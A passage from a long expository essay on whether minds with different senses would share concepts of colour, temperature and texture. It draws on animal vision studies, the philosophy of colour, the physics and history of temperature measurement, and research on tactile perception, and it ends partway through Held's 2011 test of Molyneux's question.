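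### Bees, birds and mantis shrimps

Bees have receptors for ultraviolet, blue and green. In the 1950s, Karl Daumer trained bees to tell a mixture of ultraviolet and yellow light, which bee researchers call "bee purple", from either light alone, and to tell different mixtures apart. No single wavelength can produce human purple, because it needs the blue and red cones to respond strongly while the green cones respond weakly. Bee purple likewise combines the two ends of the bee's spectrum. The two colours have the same place in the structure of each animal's colour vision, but they belong to different surfaces.

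Biologists now describe bee colours with a diagram that Lars Chittka introduced in 1992, the colour hexagon. It first converts each receptor's input P, measured relative to the background, into an excitation P/(P + 1), which levels off towards 1 as the input grows. If the excitations are e_U, e_B and e_G for ultraviolet, blue and green, the colour's position is

x = (√3/2)(e_G − e_U)

y = e_B − (e_U + e_G)/2

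Suppose our three surfaces are petals against leaves that reflect 0.1 in every band. A and C both give excitations of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75, so they land on the same point. For B, the ultraviolet excitation is 0.875 instead of 0.5, which moves it 0.375 units away, more than a third of the distance from the centre of the hexagon to a corner. So the two petals that are identical to the human-like eye are far apart for the bee. (The hexagon is itself something that humans worked out by studying a colour sense they don't have.)

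Birds provide a direct test of the difference between A and B. They have four types of cone, one of them sensitive to ultraviolet or violet light. In *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020) tested wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in Colorado over three summers. They put out a dish of sugar water and a dish of plain water, each next to a tube that glowed in a mixture of ultraviolet, blue, green and red light. They regularly swapped the positions, so a bird that relied on remembering where the sugar had been would go to the wrong dish.

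The hummingbirds learned to tell red from a mixture of red and ultraviolet, the difference that the human-like eye misses. They also learned to tell green from a mixture of green and ultraviolet, and to distinguish two such mixtures with different proportions. Across 13 experiments with colours of this kind, which no single wavelength can produce, the researchers estimate that birds familiar with the task chose the rewarded colour 83% of the time on average. The estimate was 79% for plain red against plain green and 58% for two identical lights, though the statistical model could not give an estimate below 50%.

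To see whether these distinctions matter outside the experiment, Stoddard and colleagues modelled how 965 plumage colours and 2,350 plant colours would affect a hummingbird's cones. About 30% of the plumage colours and 35% of the plant colours would strongly stimulate cones that are not neighbours in the spectrum. For humans, the figures were 7% and 19%. Their examples for the hummingbird include the petals of the common poppy, which most people would call plain red. So surfaces like B seem to be fairly common in nature, and reflectance curves are not so smooth that a surface's reflectance in the visible range determines its reflectance in the ultraviolet.

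The researchers add that their results are consistent with four-dimensional colour vision but don't prove it. A proof would have to show that four is the smallest number of lights that can match every colour the bird can see. There is supporting evidence from a fish. *Ultraviolet vision in anemonefish improves colour discrimination* reports that a model using all four of the fish's cone types fitted its behaviour best, and that each three-cone model deviated significantly from what the fish did.

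But extra receptors don't always bring extra distinctions. Mantis shrimps, which are crustaceans, have as many as 12 classes of colour receptor, while most animals use two to four. If a mantis shrimp treated all 12 responses as separate dimensions, it should be able to distinguish colours that look identical to us. Hanne Thoen and her colleagues tested this idea by training between four and seven shrimps of one small species to recognise ten colours, according to Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve Been Told*. Their paper, *A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp* (2014), reports "surprisingly poor performance" at telling wavelengths apart. Grey Matters Journal's *through the eyes of the mantis shrimp* says the shrimps did no better than chance once the gap between two wavelengths shrank to between 12 and 25 nanometres. Humans can often distinguish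 wavelengths a few nanometres apart.

*Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* concludes that the twelve receptors most likely don't make up a twelve-dimensional colour space, since no known task in nature would need one. Mantis shrimps may have scored poorly because they identify a colour largely by which receptors respond most, whereas humans and bees compare the sizes of different receptors' responses. However, *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* reports some comparison of opposing signals in mantis shrimps. Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of neural computations*, found a parallel between how mantis shrimps and primates decode colour, despite their very different eyes. An animal's receptors limit the distinctions it can make, but we have to study its behaviour to learn which distinctions it does make and which colours it treats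 as alike.

### When the eyes are alike

Colour words can be compared across human languages, whose speakers have nearly the same receptors. In 1969, the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed that languages draw their basic colour words from a common stock of 11 categories. *NICE* recounts the long dispute between universalists, who thought a shared way of seeing determines the words, and relativists, who thought people's vision is influenced by the words they use. It describes the outcome as a compromise of moderate universality. Languages differ in how many colour words they have and where the borders lie, but the differences are far from random.

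At least one boundary between colours may come fairly directly from the eye. Some languages have a single word for green and blue, but the division between warm colours, such as red and orange, and cool ones is widespread. Discover's *even monkeys can tell red from grue* reports a finding by Xiao and colleagues that this division corresponds to how strongly a colour stimulates the long-wave cones compared with the middle-wave cones. A creature without those two types of cone would not have this boundary in its visual data.

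Infants seem to have some colour categories before they can talk. They pay more attention when a colour changes to a different category than when it changes within one, according to the review of earlier work in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*. Some animals respond in a similar way. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes experiments in which pigeons learned to match colours to one of three samples and then had to match new colours. They switched between samples at much the same hues when the experimenters repeated the test with different training colours. But baboons showed no boundary between blue and green in an experiment in which humans did.

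Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, point out that the infants in these studies were at least several months old and had already spent that time among people and their coloured things. They turned to macaques, which have almost the same cones as humans but no language. In more than 209,000 trials using 64 hues, four monkeys saw a coloured disc and, after a short pause, had to pick the identical colour out of four. The researchers studied the mistakes because, if a monkey has a category centred on some colour, its mistakes should lean towards that centre, as a person who remembers "orange" might pick a more typical orange than the one she saw.

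The monkeys' mistakes did lean towards two colours, a peach and a teal. Colour categories could explain this, but so could uneven spacing between the 64 hues. The hues were meant to look evenly spaced, but nobody has managed to make such a scale perfectly even. Where hues are too close together, a monkey will make more mistakes because there are more near neighbours to confuse. If categories were the cause, the monkeys would mistake an outlying colour for the central one more often than the reverse, whereas crowding would make them confuse two neighbouring colours equally often in either direction.

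The pooled mistakes fitted crowding much better. One monkey also had lopsided mistakes around a pea green, which suggests a category that the others didn't share. This result also shows that the method could have detected common categories had there been any. When Garside and colleagues reanalysed three sets of human results from similar tasks, they found signs of shared categories as well as crowding.

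The monkeys did treat neighbouring hues as alike, so the researchers suggest that the ordering of colours is innate even if the categories are not. Macaques and humans may therefore share much of the similarity structure by default without sharing the sorting concept. Garside and colleagues propose language as the most likely reason why humans agree on categories. They infer this from four animals and from a difference between two species that also differ in other ways. The experiment is also weak evidence about red itself, because a set of equally light and equally saturated hues includes no good red or yellow.

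Language may not be necessary for forming colour categories. *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, a conference abstract (Feibes, Loggia and colleagues, 2026), describes two macaques that spent nine years learning to associate colours with twelve shapes. On a matching test like the earlier one, each showed four to six biases, compared with two in untrained monkeys. The biases were in slightly different places in the two animals, and further modelling could not determine how far they reflected categories. If the result holds up, a mind can acquire colour categories because certain colours matter to it, and two minds with the same eyes can end up with different categories because different colours matter to them.

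### What philosophers conclude about colour

Philosophers have drawn several conclusions from facts like these about what colours are, and each leads to a different expectation about other minds.

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, that natural selection has shaped it, and that colour weighs heavily in it because colour helps with finding food. He thought mature science replaces this sense with better standards of similarity, in which colour has little importance: "Color is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles." On Quine's view, we should expect alien physicists to have concepts of wavelength and reflectance, but no concept of red unless red things mattered in their daily lives.

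That seems right about physics, but it is only weak evidence against red being a convergent concept. "Tree" doesn't appear in cosmic science either, and a concept can help a mind predict the things around it without featuring in any fundamental law. A stronger objection is that the human grouping of red surfaces is useful mainly to creatures that eat, avoid or signal with the things in it.

Alex Byrne and David Hilbert hold that colours are perfectly objective. In *Color Realism and Color Science* (2003), they identify each colour with a type of reflectance, that is, a set of reflectance curves. Very roughly, a surface is reddish if its curve would make it stimulate the long-wave cones more than the middle-wave ones. Metamers then have the same colour, since their curves belong to the same type. What the curves in a type have in common is often unimportant in physics, and we single out that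 type only because of how human vision works. Similarly, whether a suitcase weighs more than 23 kilograms doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but hardly anyone except an airline has a reason to sort suitcases by that limit.

On this view, our surface A belongs to one type that also contains B and to another that also contains C. The human-like eye detects the first type and the bee-like eye the second, and neither is mistaken. A mind with a spectrometer could measure everything needed to decide whether a surface is red, but it would have little reason to pick out that set of curves until it learned how human cones work. So if Byrne and Hilbert are right, we should expect different minds to come to share the sorting concept when they need it, but we have no reason to expect them to share it by default.

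In *The Red and the Real* (2009), Jonathan Cohen argues that colours are relations between objects, perceivers and viewing conditions, so a surface has no colour independently of who is looking. He argues mainly from variation in what people see. Even people with normal colour vision disagree about which shade of green contains no trace of blue or yellow, and he sees no principled way to declare one of them right. He concludes that the same paint can be pure green for one person and bluish green for another in the same viewing conditions. Byrne and Hilbert reply that somebody may be wrong, even if we never find out who.

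For Cohen, A and B are the same colour for humans and different colours for bees, and there is no further question about whether they are really the same. An alien that learned about red would be learning about a relation that involves us. It would have reason to do this if it wanted to predict humans, just as it might learn our laws. No sorting experiment could decide between Cohen's view and Byrne and Hilbert's, because both allow for the same behaviour. They disagree about an alien that groups surfaces by the right set of curves without having heard of humans. On Byrne and Hilbert's account it has found redness, while on Cohen's it has found only the physical side of a relation to perceivers it knows nothing about.

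Evan Thompson's ecological view (*Colour Vision*, 1995) also makes colours relational, but puts more emphasis on how an animal lives. He objects to the assumption that colour vision exists to recover the reflectances of surfaces. Animals also use it to separate objects from backgrounds, recognise mates and find food, and their activities change the surroundings in which they see. Flowers are an example. Chittka argued in 1996 that receptors like the bee's are much older than flowers, because distantly related arthropods have them too. If so, flowers evolved colours to suit eyes that already existed. Some of the clusters that a bee finds among petals would then exist because of the eyes of the bee's ancestors and their relatives, just as the standard reds of fire engines and stop signs exist because of human eyes.

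Thompson's ecological view suggests that minds will share colour concepts to the extent that they share ways of life as well as receptors. Macaques with human-like cones but without human-like colour borders fit this view, and so do the two monkeys that apparently formed new categories after nine years with a set of coloured shapes. It would have counted against the view if untrained macaques had the same categories as English speakers. The view also allows for some agreement between animals with different eyes. A bird and a monkey that eat the same berries both need to tell ripe from unripe, so they might sort those berries the same way but differ on most other things that a human would call red.

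## Is temperature less dependent on human senses than colour?

A creature's receptors and way of life both affect which surfaces it would group as red. Thermodynamic temperature ought to depend less on either, because physicists can define it without mentioning creatures, as the quantity that determines which way heat flows between bodies in contact. The word "temperature" can also mean felt warmth, which is what you notice when you put your hand on a radiator. The two usually go together, but tiles feel colder underfoot than a bath mat that has been in the same room all night, though both are at the same temperature.

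### One number for each body

If you drop a hot brick into a bucket of cold water, heat passes from the brick to the water until they reach thermal equilibrium, the state in which no more heat flows between them. Equilibrium carries over from one pair of bodies to another. If the brick is in equilibrium with the water, and the water with a bottle of oil, then the brick and the oil will exchange no heat when they touch. We know this from experiment and not from logic. (Two people who each get on with a third don't always get on with each other.)

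Because two bodies that are each in thermal equilibrium with a third are also in equilibrium with each other, a single number for each body is enough to predict the direction of heat flow. Bodies with equal numbers exchange no heat. Otherwise, heat flows from the body with the higher number to the one with the lower, whatever they are made of. A mind that treated every pair of objects separately would have to learn 4,950 facts for a hundred objects, and many of them would change whenever one object warmed up. A mind with the concept of temperature needs only a hundred numbers, though it must also know about the materials to predict how fast the heat will flow.

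This argument settles only the order of the numbers. Two minds could space their scales differently, or even assign lower numbers to hotter things, and still have the same information.

### What a gas keeps from its past

Wentworth and Lorell use a gas in a sealed, insulated box to show why minds would track such a quantity when making predictions. The gas's exact state is the position and velocity of every molecule. When two molecules collide, a slight difference in where they strike each other greatly changes the directions in which they leave, so a small error about one molecule's path grows with every collision. In ordinary air the error might grow a hundredfold each time. Even an error of one part in 10²⁰ would then ruin the prediction after ten collisions, or about two billionths of a second.

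The total energy, however, stays the same, because molecules only pass energy to one another when they collide and none escapes through the insulation. Predicting the state of the gas an hour from now therefore requires only its average energy, the size of the box and the number of molecules. In the theory's terms, average energy is a natural latent between the earlier and later states, because it accounts for what they have in common and can be worked out from either. For a simple gas such as helium, the average energy of a molecule is (3/2)kT, where k is a fixed constant and T is the temperature, so temperature carries the same information as average energy.

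This argument doesn't depend on any particular sense. A creature that could see individual molecules would know more about the gas at first, but it would lose track of them almost as quickly as we would. The laws of motion preserve the details in principle, but only a mind with practically unlimited precision could keep track of them.

Average energy and temperature are no longer interchangeable when you compare different materials. A kilogram of water takes up much more heat than a kilogram of steel when each warms by a degree, yet no heat flows between them if they are at the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar comparison with gas in pistons. A small sample of the gas in one piston gives you the temperature, pressure and density of the rest. If two pistons push against each other, they settle at the same pressure but may keep different temperatures. If they are in thermal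 contact instead, they settle at the same temperature. So temperature is the natural latent across bodies that exchange heat, and pressure is the natural latent across bodies that push against each other.

### What the skin responds to

*Thermal touch* (Jones, 2009) describes separate cold and warm receptors in human skin, which has no sensor that works like a thermometer. Cold receptors respond at skin temperatures from 5 to 43 °C and are most active at about 25 °C, while warm receptors are most active at about 45 °C. Between 30 and 36 °C, the normal range for skin, both types are active but people generally feel neither warm nor cold. Other receptors produce pain when the skin gets much colder or hotter.

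All of these receptors respond to the temperature of the skin around them, not the temperature of the object. The sensation also depends on how fast the skin's temperature changes. According to Jones, people whose skin is at 33 °C can detect a fall of 0.11 °C or a rise of 0.20 °C at the base of the thumb. But if the temperature changes more slowly than half a degree per minute, they may not notice a difference of 4 or 5 °C within the neutral range. When a larger area of skin is warmed, it tends to feel hotter, not larger, because the nervous system adds up signals from across the skin. Sensitivity varies a hundredfold over the body, with the cheeks and lips the most sensitive and the feet the least.

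Some chemicals produce sensations of heat or cold without any change in temperature. *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception* (van Westen, 2023) explains that menthol activates a protein involved in sensing cold, and that capsaicin, the pungent compound in chillies, activates one involved in sensing painful heat. Birds are not sensitive to capsaicin, so a parrot that learned English would have no reason to call a chilli "hot".

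Locke discussed the best-known temperature illusion in his *Essay*. In the version that van Westen describes, you keep one hand in water at 40 °C and the other in water at 10 °C for several minutes, then put both in a bowl of water at 27 °C. This water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Locke pointed out that the same water can't be both hot and cold, so at least one of these sensations can't resemble anything in the water.

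Van Westen cites experiments by Tritsch in 1990 which found that the illusion occurs only over a limited range of temperatures. The range was narrower when people gripped solid probes, and the effect was weaker still when they used only their fingertips. In a 1970 study by Egeth, the effect sometimes reversed. People rested their hands on plates at slightly different temperatures, such as 35 and 32 °C, then touched two equally hot plates. In some conditions, the final plate felt warmer to the hand that had been on the warmer plate.

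### Steel and wood at the same temperature

You don't need to soak your hands to see that felt warmth and temperature differ. A steel railing and a wooden one that have stood in the same room overnight have the same temperature, but the steel feels colder. The explanation is a property called thermal effusivity, which measures how readily a material exchanges heat with something that touches it. It is the square root of the material's conductivity times its density times its specific heat:

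e = √(kρc)

When two thick bodies with temperatures T₁ and T₂ come into perfect contact, the surface between them quickly reaches

T = (e₁T₁ + e₂T₂)/(e₁ + e₂)

This is an average of the two starting temperatures in which the material with the higher effusivity counts for more. In standard units, typical values of e are about 1,200 for skin, 14,000 for ordinary steel and 400 for wood. If the skin starts at 33 °C and both railings are at 20 °C, the contact temperatures are:

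- **Steel:** (1,200 × 33 + 14,000 × 20)/15,200 ≈ 21 °C
- **Wood:** (1,200 × 33 + 400 × 20)/1,600 ≈ 30 °C

So, by the formula, two objects at the same temperature bring the surface of the skin to temperatures about nine degrees apart. In practice the skin cools less, partly because a hand never makes perfect contact. Jones reports that touching copper at room temperature for ten seconds can cool the skin by as much as 5 °C, compared with less than 2 °C for plastic. The difference between metals and poor conductors is still large, and people use it to tell what an object is made of.

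The same formula shows that the skin has its own version of metamers. A wooden railing at about −15 °C would produce the same contact temperature as a steel one at 20 °C. Someone judging only by contact temperature would group the two railings together, even though the wooden one is 35 degrees colder and heat would flow between them.

A different body would group them differently. Suppose a frog with skin at 10 °C touches the steel and wooden railings, both at 20 °C, and assume that its skin has the same effusivity as ours. The contact temperature is about 19 °C for steel and 12.5 °C for wood, so the steel, which feels colder than the wood to us, warms the frog's skin more and feels warmer to it. If the frog's skin were at 20 °C, neither railing would change the skin's temperature.

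A commenter on *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, imagining how to invent temperature from scratch, suggests a simple way round the problem. You leave another object against the railing until they reach equilibrium, then touch that object instead of the railing. If you always use the same object, differences in material no longer affect the result. The commenter imagines doing this for every pairing of a hundred objects and finding that, whichever one you use as the tool, the others rank in the same order, which you wouldn't get by touching them with your bare hand. The tool is nearly a thermometer, but somebody still has to judge how warm it feels.

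### Do thermal receptors track temperature?

In *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States*, the philosopher Kathleen Akins (1996) uses these facts about the skin to argue against what she calls the traditional view, that the senses give the brain an accurate and neutral account of the world. On this view, a thermal receptor should give a particular signal when, and only when, the skin is at a particular temperature. The signals should also preserve the relations between temperatures, without exaggeration.

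Van Westen argues that the receptors fail on every count. The activity of cold receptors rises and then falls as the skin cools, so the same firing rate can mean 21 °C or 29 °C. The mix of warm and cold receptors varies across the body, so the same temperature produces different signals in different places. Both kinds also overreact briefly when the temperature changes.

In a passage reproduced in UCSD's lecture slides *What is Represented in the Brain?*, Akins describes the system as "one solution to man's various thermal needs", such as the need for a warning before heat damages the skin, rather than as a bad thermometer. She calls such sensory systems narcissistic because their signals depend on what matters to the organism. She argues that we should ask what a sense does for the animal instead of what it detects.

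Van Westen replies that the signals can still represent temperature. The ambiguity between 21 °C and 29 °C might disappear if the brain also used the warm receptors. Akins had already objected that the brain would need to know the ratio of warm to cold receptors at each spot on the skin to combine their signals. But van Westen cites a 2020 study of mice by Paricio-Montesinos and colleagues, which suggests a simpler method. Warming the skin activates some nerve fibres and silences others, and this pattern distinguishes warm from cool without the brain needing to know the ratio. Mice that lacked a protein for sensing cold also lost the ability to perceive warmth.

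Van Westen also thinks that Akins demands too close a correlation, since an imperfect signal can still carry useful information. People can also correct for some of the distortions. Parents, for example, often test a baby's milk on the inside of the arm, where they can judge its temperature more reliably than with the hand. Van Westen thinks the overreaction to change may be a warning that the skin is about to become dangerously hot or cold.

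Fulkerson (2014), in *Rethinking the senses and their interactions*, argues that the receptors don't have to serve only one purpose. The same nerve endings help to regulate the body's temperature and contribute to pain. They also combine with touch when somebody tests bathwater, which gives the person information about the water. Experiments on rats suggest that some of these functions can work independently. Van Westen describes rats that still avoided floor plates that were too hot or too cold, despite damage to the part of the brain that lets them discriminate between temperatures.

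Richard Gray has proposed that the sensations instead represent the flow of heat into or out of the body. This would explain why the steel railing feels colder than the wooden one, since steel draws heat from the hand faster. Van Westen objects that air at 37 °C feels hot to most people, even though there is almost no temperature difference to drive heat into or out of the body. In a comfortable room we lose heat all the time without feeling cold.

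It makes little difference to convergence which of them is right, because on all of these accounts we would expect different animals to feel the same object differently. Van Westen thinks his disagreement with Akins is partly about the word "represent". He defends the receptors by showing how their peculiarities help a body that must stay near 37 °C, and an animal with other needs could have different ones.

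### How thermometers replaced the hand

Humans nevertheless got from these sensations to the quantity that physicists use, a history that the philosopher Hasok Chang traces in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early in that history, in 1693, Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another", as quoted in NYU course notes on Chang's book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*.

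The obvious solution was to agree on fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer that you already trust. This was a real problem, because water's boiling temperature varies slightly even when the air pressure is constant.

Chang's answer is a process he calls epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, people start inquiry from an imperfect position and use the results to correct it. They first judged temperature by touch. They then built thermoscopes, tubes in which air or liquid expanded as it warmed, which could show that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much. They had reason to trust a thermoscope because it mostly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and they could then use it to overrule that sense in particular cases. For example, when two hands in one bowl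 feel different temperatures, the thermoscope still settles at a single level.

Putting numbers on the scale was harder. Air, mercury and alcohol expand differently, so thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points disagreed in between. In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which was right by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the mixture's temperature should be. His scale had 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water. According to NYU, when the calculated temperature was 40, a mercury thermometer read 38.6. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and nobody could check this without a thermometer already known to be accurate.

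In the 1840s, Victor Regnault avoided this assumption by comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. If two of them disagree, at least one must be wrong, whatever the true temperature is. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when they contained air at different densities.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not rely on any particular substance. The definition he eventually adopted uses an ideal heat engine, one that wastes nothing. If it takes heat Q₁ from a hot body and gives heat Q₂ to a cold one, then the ratio of their temperatures is

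T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Every ideal engine working between the same hot and cold bodies has the same ratio of heat taken in to heat given out, whether it runs on steam or ammonia. For boiling water and melting ice, the ratio is about 1.37. Alien engineers could work this out even if they couldn't feel hot and cold.

*On inventing temperature and the realness of properties* concludes from this history that when instruments of very different designs agree, their readings probably have a single cause. It also argues that a cause that affects many things in simple ways is a good candidate for a real property. The essay adds that agreement isn't proof, because two distinct properties might happen to vary together over the range people have tested.

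Chang's history covers only humans, who all started from the same sensations, so it can't show that minds without a thermal sense would arrive at the same quantity. Temperature's many effects are better evidence that they would. UCSD calls temperature an "invented concept", but gives reasons for inventing it that would apply to other minds too. Water freezes and boils at particular temperatures, and the speed of many chemical reactions depends on temperature. Any species that smelted metal or preserved food would have a reason to look for what these processes have in common.

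Different minds could converge on the concept of temperature by default, but it might take a long time. For most of their history, humans had words for hot and cold but no concept of a measurable quantity behind them, so a creature that did no chemistry or engineering might never form one.

### Was temperature rightly on the list?

When Wentworth and Lorell listed temperature with colour and texture, they meant the latent variable over what a hand feels on different parts of an object. This variable is not thermodynamic temperature, because the steel and wooden railings feel different to the hand even though they are at the same temperature.

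Even on a single object, sensations may agree partly because of the perceiver's skin and nervous system. Jones describes an experiment in which people could not distinguish two thermal stimuli on the same fingertip, but could do so quite reliably when the stimuli were on fingers of opposite hands. If the nervous system blends nearby signals, neighbouring patches will feel alike even when the object's temperature varies between them.

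Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion is therefore right about felt warmth but wrong about physical temperature, which their own gas example treats as a natural latent. Everyday temperature words mostly describe felt warmth. "Lukewarm" means roughly "close to the temperature of human skin", and a bath we call lukewarm could kill a polar fish. Air and water at 37 °C don't feel equally hot, even to the same person.

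Different minds could still agree on the order of temperatures as well as on thermometer readings. Anyone who has the concept of temperature as a quantity will agree that 30 °C lies between 20 °C and 40 °C, wherever they draw the line between warm and hot. This order is part of the similarity structure of temperatures and, unlike the similarities between colours, it doesn't depend on the body.

### Does colour have a physical partner?

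Van Westen says he first chose temperature perception because he expected it to be simple. He thought it gave access to one well-defined physical quantity, whereas the properties vision is tuned to are still debated. He soon found that the sense was complicated, but he still holds that all its functions concern temperature. There is no equally good candidate for what colour vision is about.

When people look for a physical property that corresponds to colour, they usually mention wavelength first. Wavelength can account for the colours of a laser or a rainbow, but most surfaces reflect a broad mixture of wavelengths. Brown and purple don't appear in the rainbow, and a surface looks brown only when it is darker than its surroundings.

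Reflectance does apply to ordinary surfaces, but it is a whole curve rather than a single number. Surfaces also don't settle at a common reflectance when they touch. A red cup and a green cup can touch for years without either changing colour, so no equivalent of thermal equilibrium places every surface on a single scale.

Reflectance curves help to predict other things, such as which pigment a paint contains or how much it will heat up in the sun. But a chemist would identify the pigment from the details of the curve, and heating depends on the total light absorbed, including infrared, so "red" is a poor summary for either purpose. Physicists can replace "hot" with a number that predicts more than the word did, but they have no such number for "red".

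Colour does closely follow a single physical quantity, temperature, in the common case of objects hot enough to glow. As a blacksmith heats an iron bar, it glows red, then orange, then yellow, and he can judge from the colour when it is ready to work. The rule doesn't apply to objects that aren't glowing, such as a tomato.

Measuring temperature also depends less on human senses than measuring colour does. People can build a thermometer without knowing anything about the nerve endings in human skin. But to calculate whether two paints will match, engineers combine the paints' reflectance curves with a table of how an average human observer responds to each wavelength. An international commission adopted this table in 1931. Engineers would need a different table to calculate whether the paints would match for bees.

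## Do texture and taste depend on a single sense?

An engineer who wants to know how rough a machined part is doesn't need a table of human responses, as she would to match two paints. She draws a fine stylus across the surface and records its height h(x) at each point x along a line of length L. The commonest measure, average roughness, is the surface's mean distance from its own average height h̄:

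Ra = (1/L) ∫ |h(x) − h̄| dx

Felt roughness therefore corresponds to a physical measurement, much as felt warmth does, but average roughness leaves out a lot. Two surfaces with ridges of the same height can have the same average roughness even if the ridges are 2 millimetres apart on one and a tenth of a millimetre apart on the other, and the two surfaces feel quite different.

Texture is on Wentworth and Lorell's list of possible exceptions, but people detect it with more than their skin. Levinson and Majid's *Differential Ineffability and the Senses* includes roughness among the qualities that Aristotle thought people could both see and feel. But we seem to perceive sweetness only through taste.

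### How touch detects texture

The psychologist David Katz proposed in 1925 that touch detects texture in two ways. If you press a fingertip against a comb, the teeth dent the skin, and receptors about a millimetre apart respond more strongly where the dent is deeper. The pattern of activity across the receptors matches the pattern of the teeth, so you can feel the comb without moving your finger. This can't work for silk, because many threads fit between one receptor and the next. But when the finger slides over silk, the threads make the skin vibrate, which other receptors detect. Mark Hollins and Ryan Risner supported this idea in 2000 with experiments in which people could tell coarse surfaces apart with a still finger, but had to move it to tell fine ones apart.

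Vibration is an ambiguous signal. Ridges d millimetres apart, passing under a finger that moves at v millimetres per second, shake the skin at a frequency of

f = v/d

A finger moving at 40 millimetres per second across ridges 0.2 millimetres apart produces 200 vibrations per second. Ridges twice as far apart produce the same frequency if the finger moves twice as fast. Yet people's judgments of roughness hardly change with the speed of the finger, so the nervous system must use more than the frequency to judge roughness.

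Some of the vibration also reaches the ear. If you rub your hands together while headphones play the sound back with its high frequencies boosted, your skin may feel as dry as parchment. According to *Early- and Late-Onset Blindness Both Curb Audiotactile Integration on the Parchment-Skin Illusion*, sighted people consistently experienced this illusion, but blind people did not, whether they had lost their sight early or late. So even among humans, hearing doesn't always affect touch in the same way.

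Sight gives some of the same information about texture as touch, because bumps cast small shadows and scatter light. In an experiment by Bergmann Tiest and Kappers, described in *Visual and Haptic Representations of Material Properties* (Baumgartner, Wiebel and Gegenfurtner, 2013), people ranked samples by roughness, once by eye and once by hand. The two rankings matched the physical measurements about equally well. According to *Exploring Tactile Perceptual Dimensions Using Materials Associated with Sensory Vocabulary*, people average the two estimates when they can both see and feel a surface.

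The look of a rough surface changes with the lighting. Kangur (2023) considers two ways people might compare a seen surface with a felt one. They might use only visual features that stay the same in any light, or they might translate the changing features into tactile ones. In the first case, sight and touch have some features in common, while in the second the mind has to connect different ones.

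### Do materials look and feel alike in the same ways?

Baumgartner and her co-authors compared the two senses over a much wider range of materials. They used 84 samples of plastic, paper, fabric, fur, leather, stone, metal and wood. Twelve students rated each sample from 1 to 7 on ten properties, including roughness, hardness, warmth, glossiness and colourfulness. Each student did this once by sight alone and once by touch alone. For the touch ratings, they wore a blindfold and earphones that played noise to cover the sound of their hands.

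The two sets of ratings correlated for all ten properties, from 0.40 for "texture", which here meant how patterned the surface was, to 0.83 for hardness, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For both sight and touch, two dimensions captured most of the variation in the ratings, one running roughly from smooth to rough and the other from soft to hard. When the researchers mapped the samples on these dimensions and laid one sense's map over the other's, most samples landed in similar places, so materials that look alike also tend to feel alike. The maps also matched when the researchers used only the first half of each person's session, before anyone had switched senses, so people weren't just remembering samples they had already seen or felt.

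This doesn't prove that both senses detect the same properties. Nobody can feel colour, yet blindfolded people's ratings of colourfulness correlated with their ratings by sight, presumably because they had learned that fabrics are often bright and stones usually grey. Similarly, someone who judges by eye that a metal plate will feel cold relies on having touched metal before. Touch was also less useful than sight for identifying materials. Five other people who only felt the samples put 66% of them in the right category, often mistaking metal for plastic, while five who only saw them got 90% right.

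If sighted people's judgments by touch depended heavily on what they had seen, then people who had never seen anything should organise materials differently. Baumgartner, Wiebel and Gegenfurtner (2015), in *A comparison of haptic material perception in blind and sighted individuals*, tested this with congenitally blind participants. Their ratings produced a map very like that of blindfolded sighted people, and the two groups identified materials equally well by touch. *Perception and Appreciation of Tactile Objects* (2022) also found no difference in judgments of smoothness and softness between people born blind, people who became blind later and sighted people. (The groups do differ somewhat when they sort animals by texture, as *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* notes, but few people have ever felt a rhinoceros.)

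So people can learn the similarity structure of materials without sight. A person with sight but no touch would probably learn less of it, at least about hardness. *Image Statistics and the Representation of Material Properties in the Visual Cortex* classes hardness as mainly tactile, surface pattern as easier to judge by eye, and roughness as easy to judge by either sense. "Texture" covers at least surface pattern and roughness, which don't depend on the same senses.

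A mind might not need skin either. In *Unsupervised learning of haptic material properties*, people slid a steel-tipped pen over the same kinds of sample for ten seconds. They couldn't see or hear the contact, so they had to rely mostly on vibration. Two dimensions captured 65.9% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 70.8% when people used their bare hands in the 2013 experiment. The two sets of ratings were therefore about equally orderly, though this doesn't show that they had the same dimensions.

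All of these people had human-sized hands, and what counts as rough depends partly on the size of whatever touches the surface. Suppose one road is flat but gritty, and another is smooth but has long, low waves. A skateboarder would call the first road rougher, while the driver of a fast car might say the second was. So roughness, unlike temperature, doesn't put things in a single order that every mind would accept. Minds with bodies of different sizes could still agree about roughness at a stated scale, and many would have reasons to track it, since it affects grip, wear and how well a lid seals.

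### Molyneux's question

If a mind can perceive a property through two senses, does it have one concept of that property or two? In 1688 William Molyneux put a version of this question to Locke. He asked whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if they suddenly gained sight. Both men thought the person could not. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that, on the standard reading, the question is whether sight and touch share a spatial structure. We presumably don't have to learn that a flash we see and a tap we feel happen at the same moment, and perhaps we don't have to learn that a seen corner matches a felt one either.

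In 2011, Richard Held and his colleagues published a test of the question. They worked with five people in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been born with cataracts or clouded corneas and could see little more than light and dark before surgery. Within two days of an operation on the first eye, each of them saw or felt a large toy block, then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they used only touch and 92% when they used only sight. When they felt the first block and had to find it by sight, they were right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

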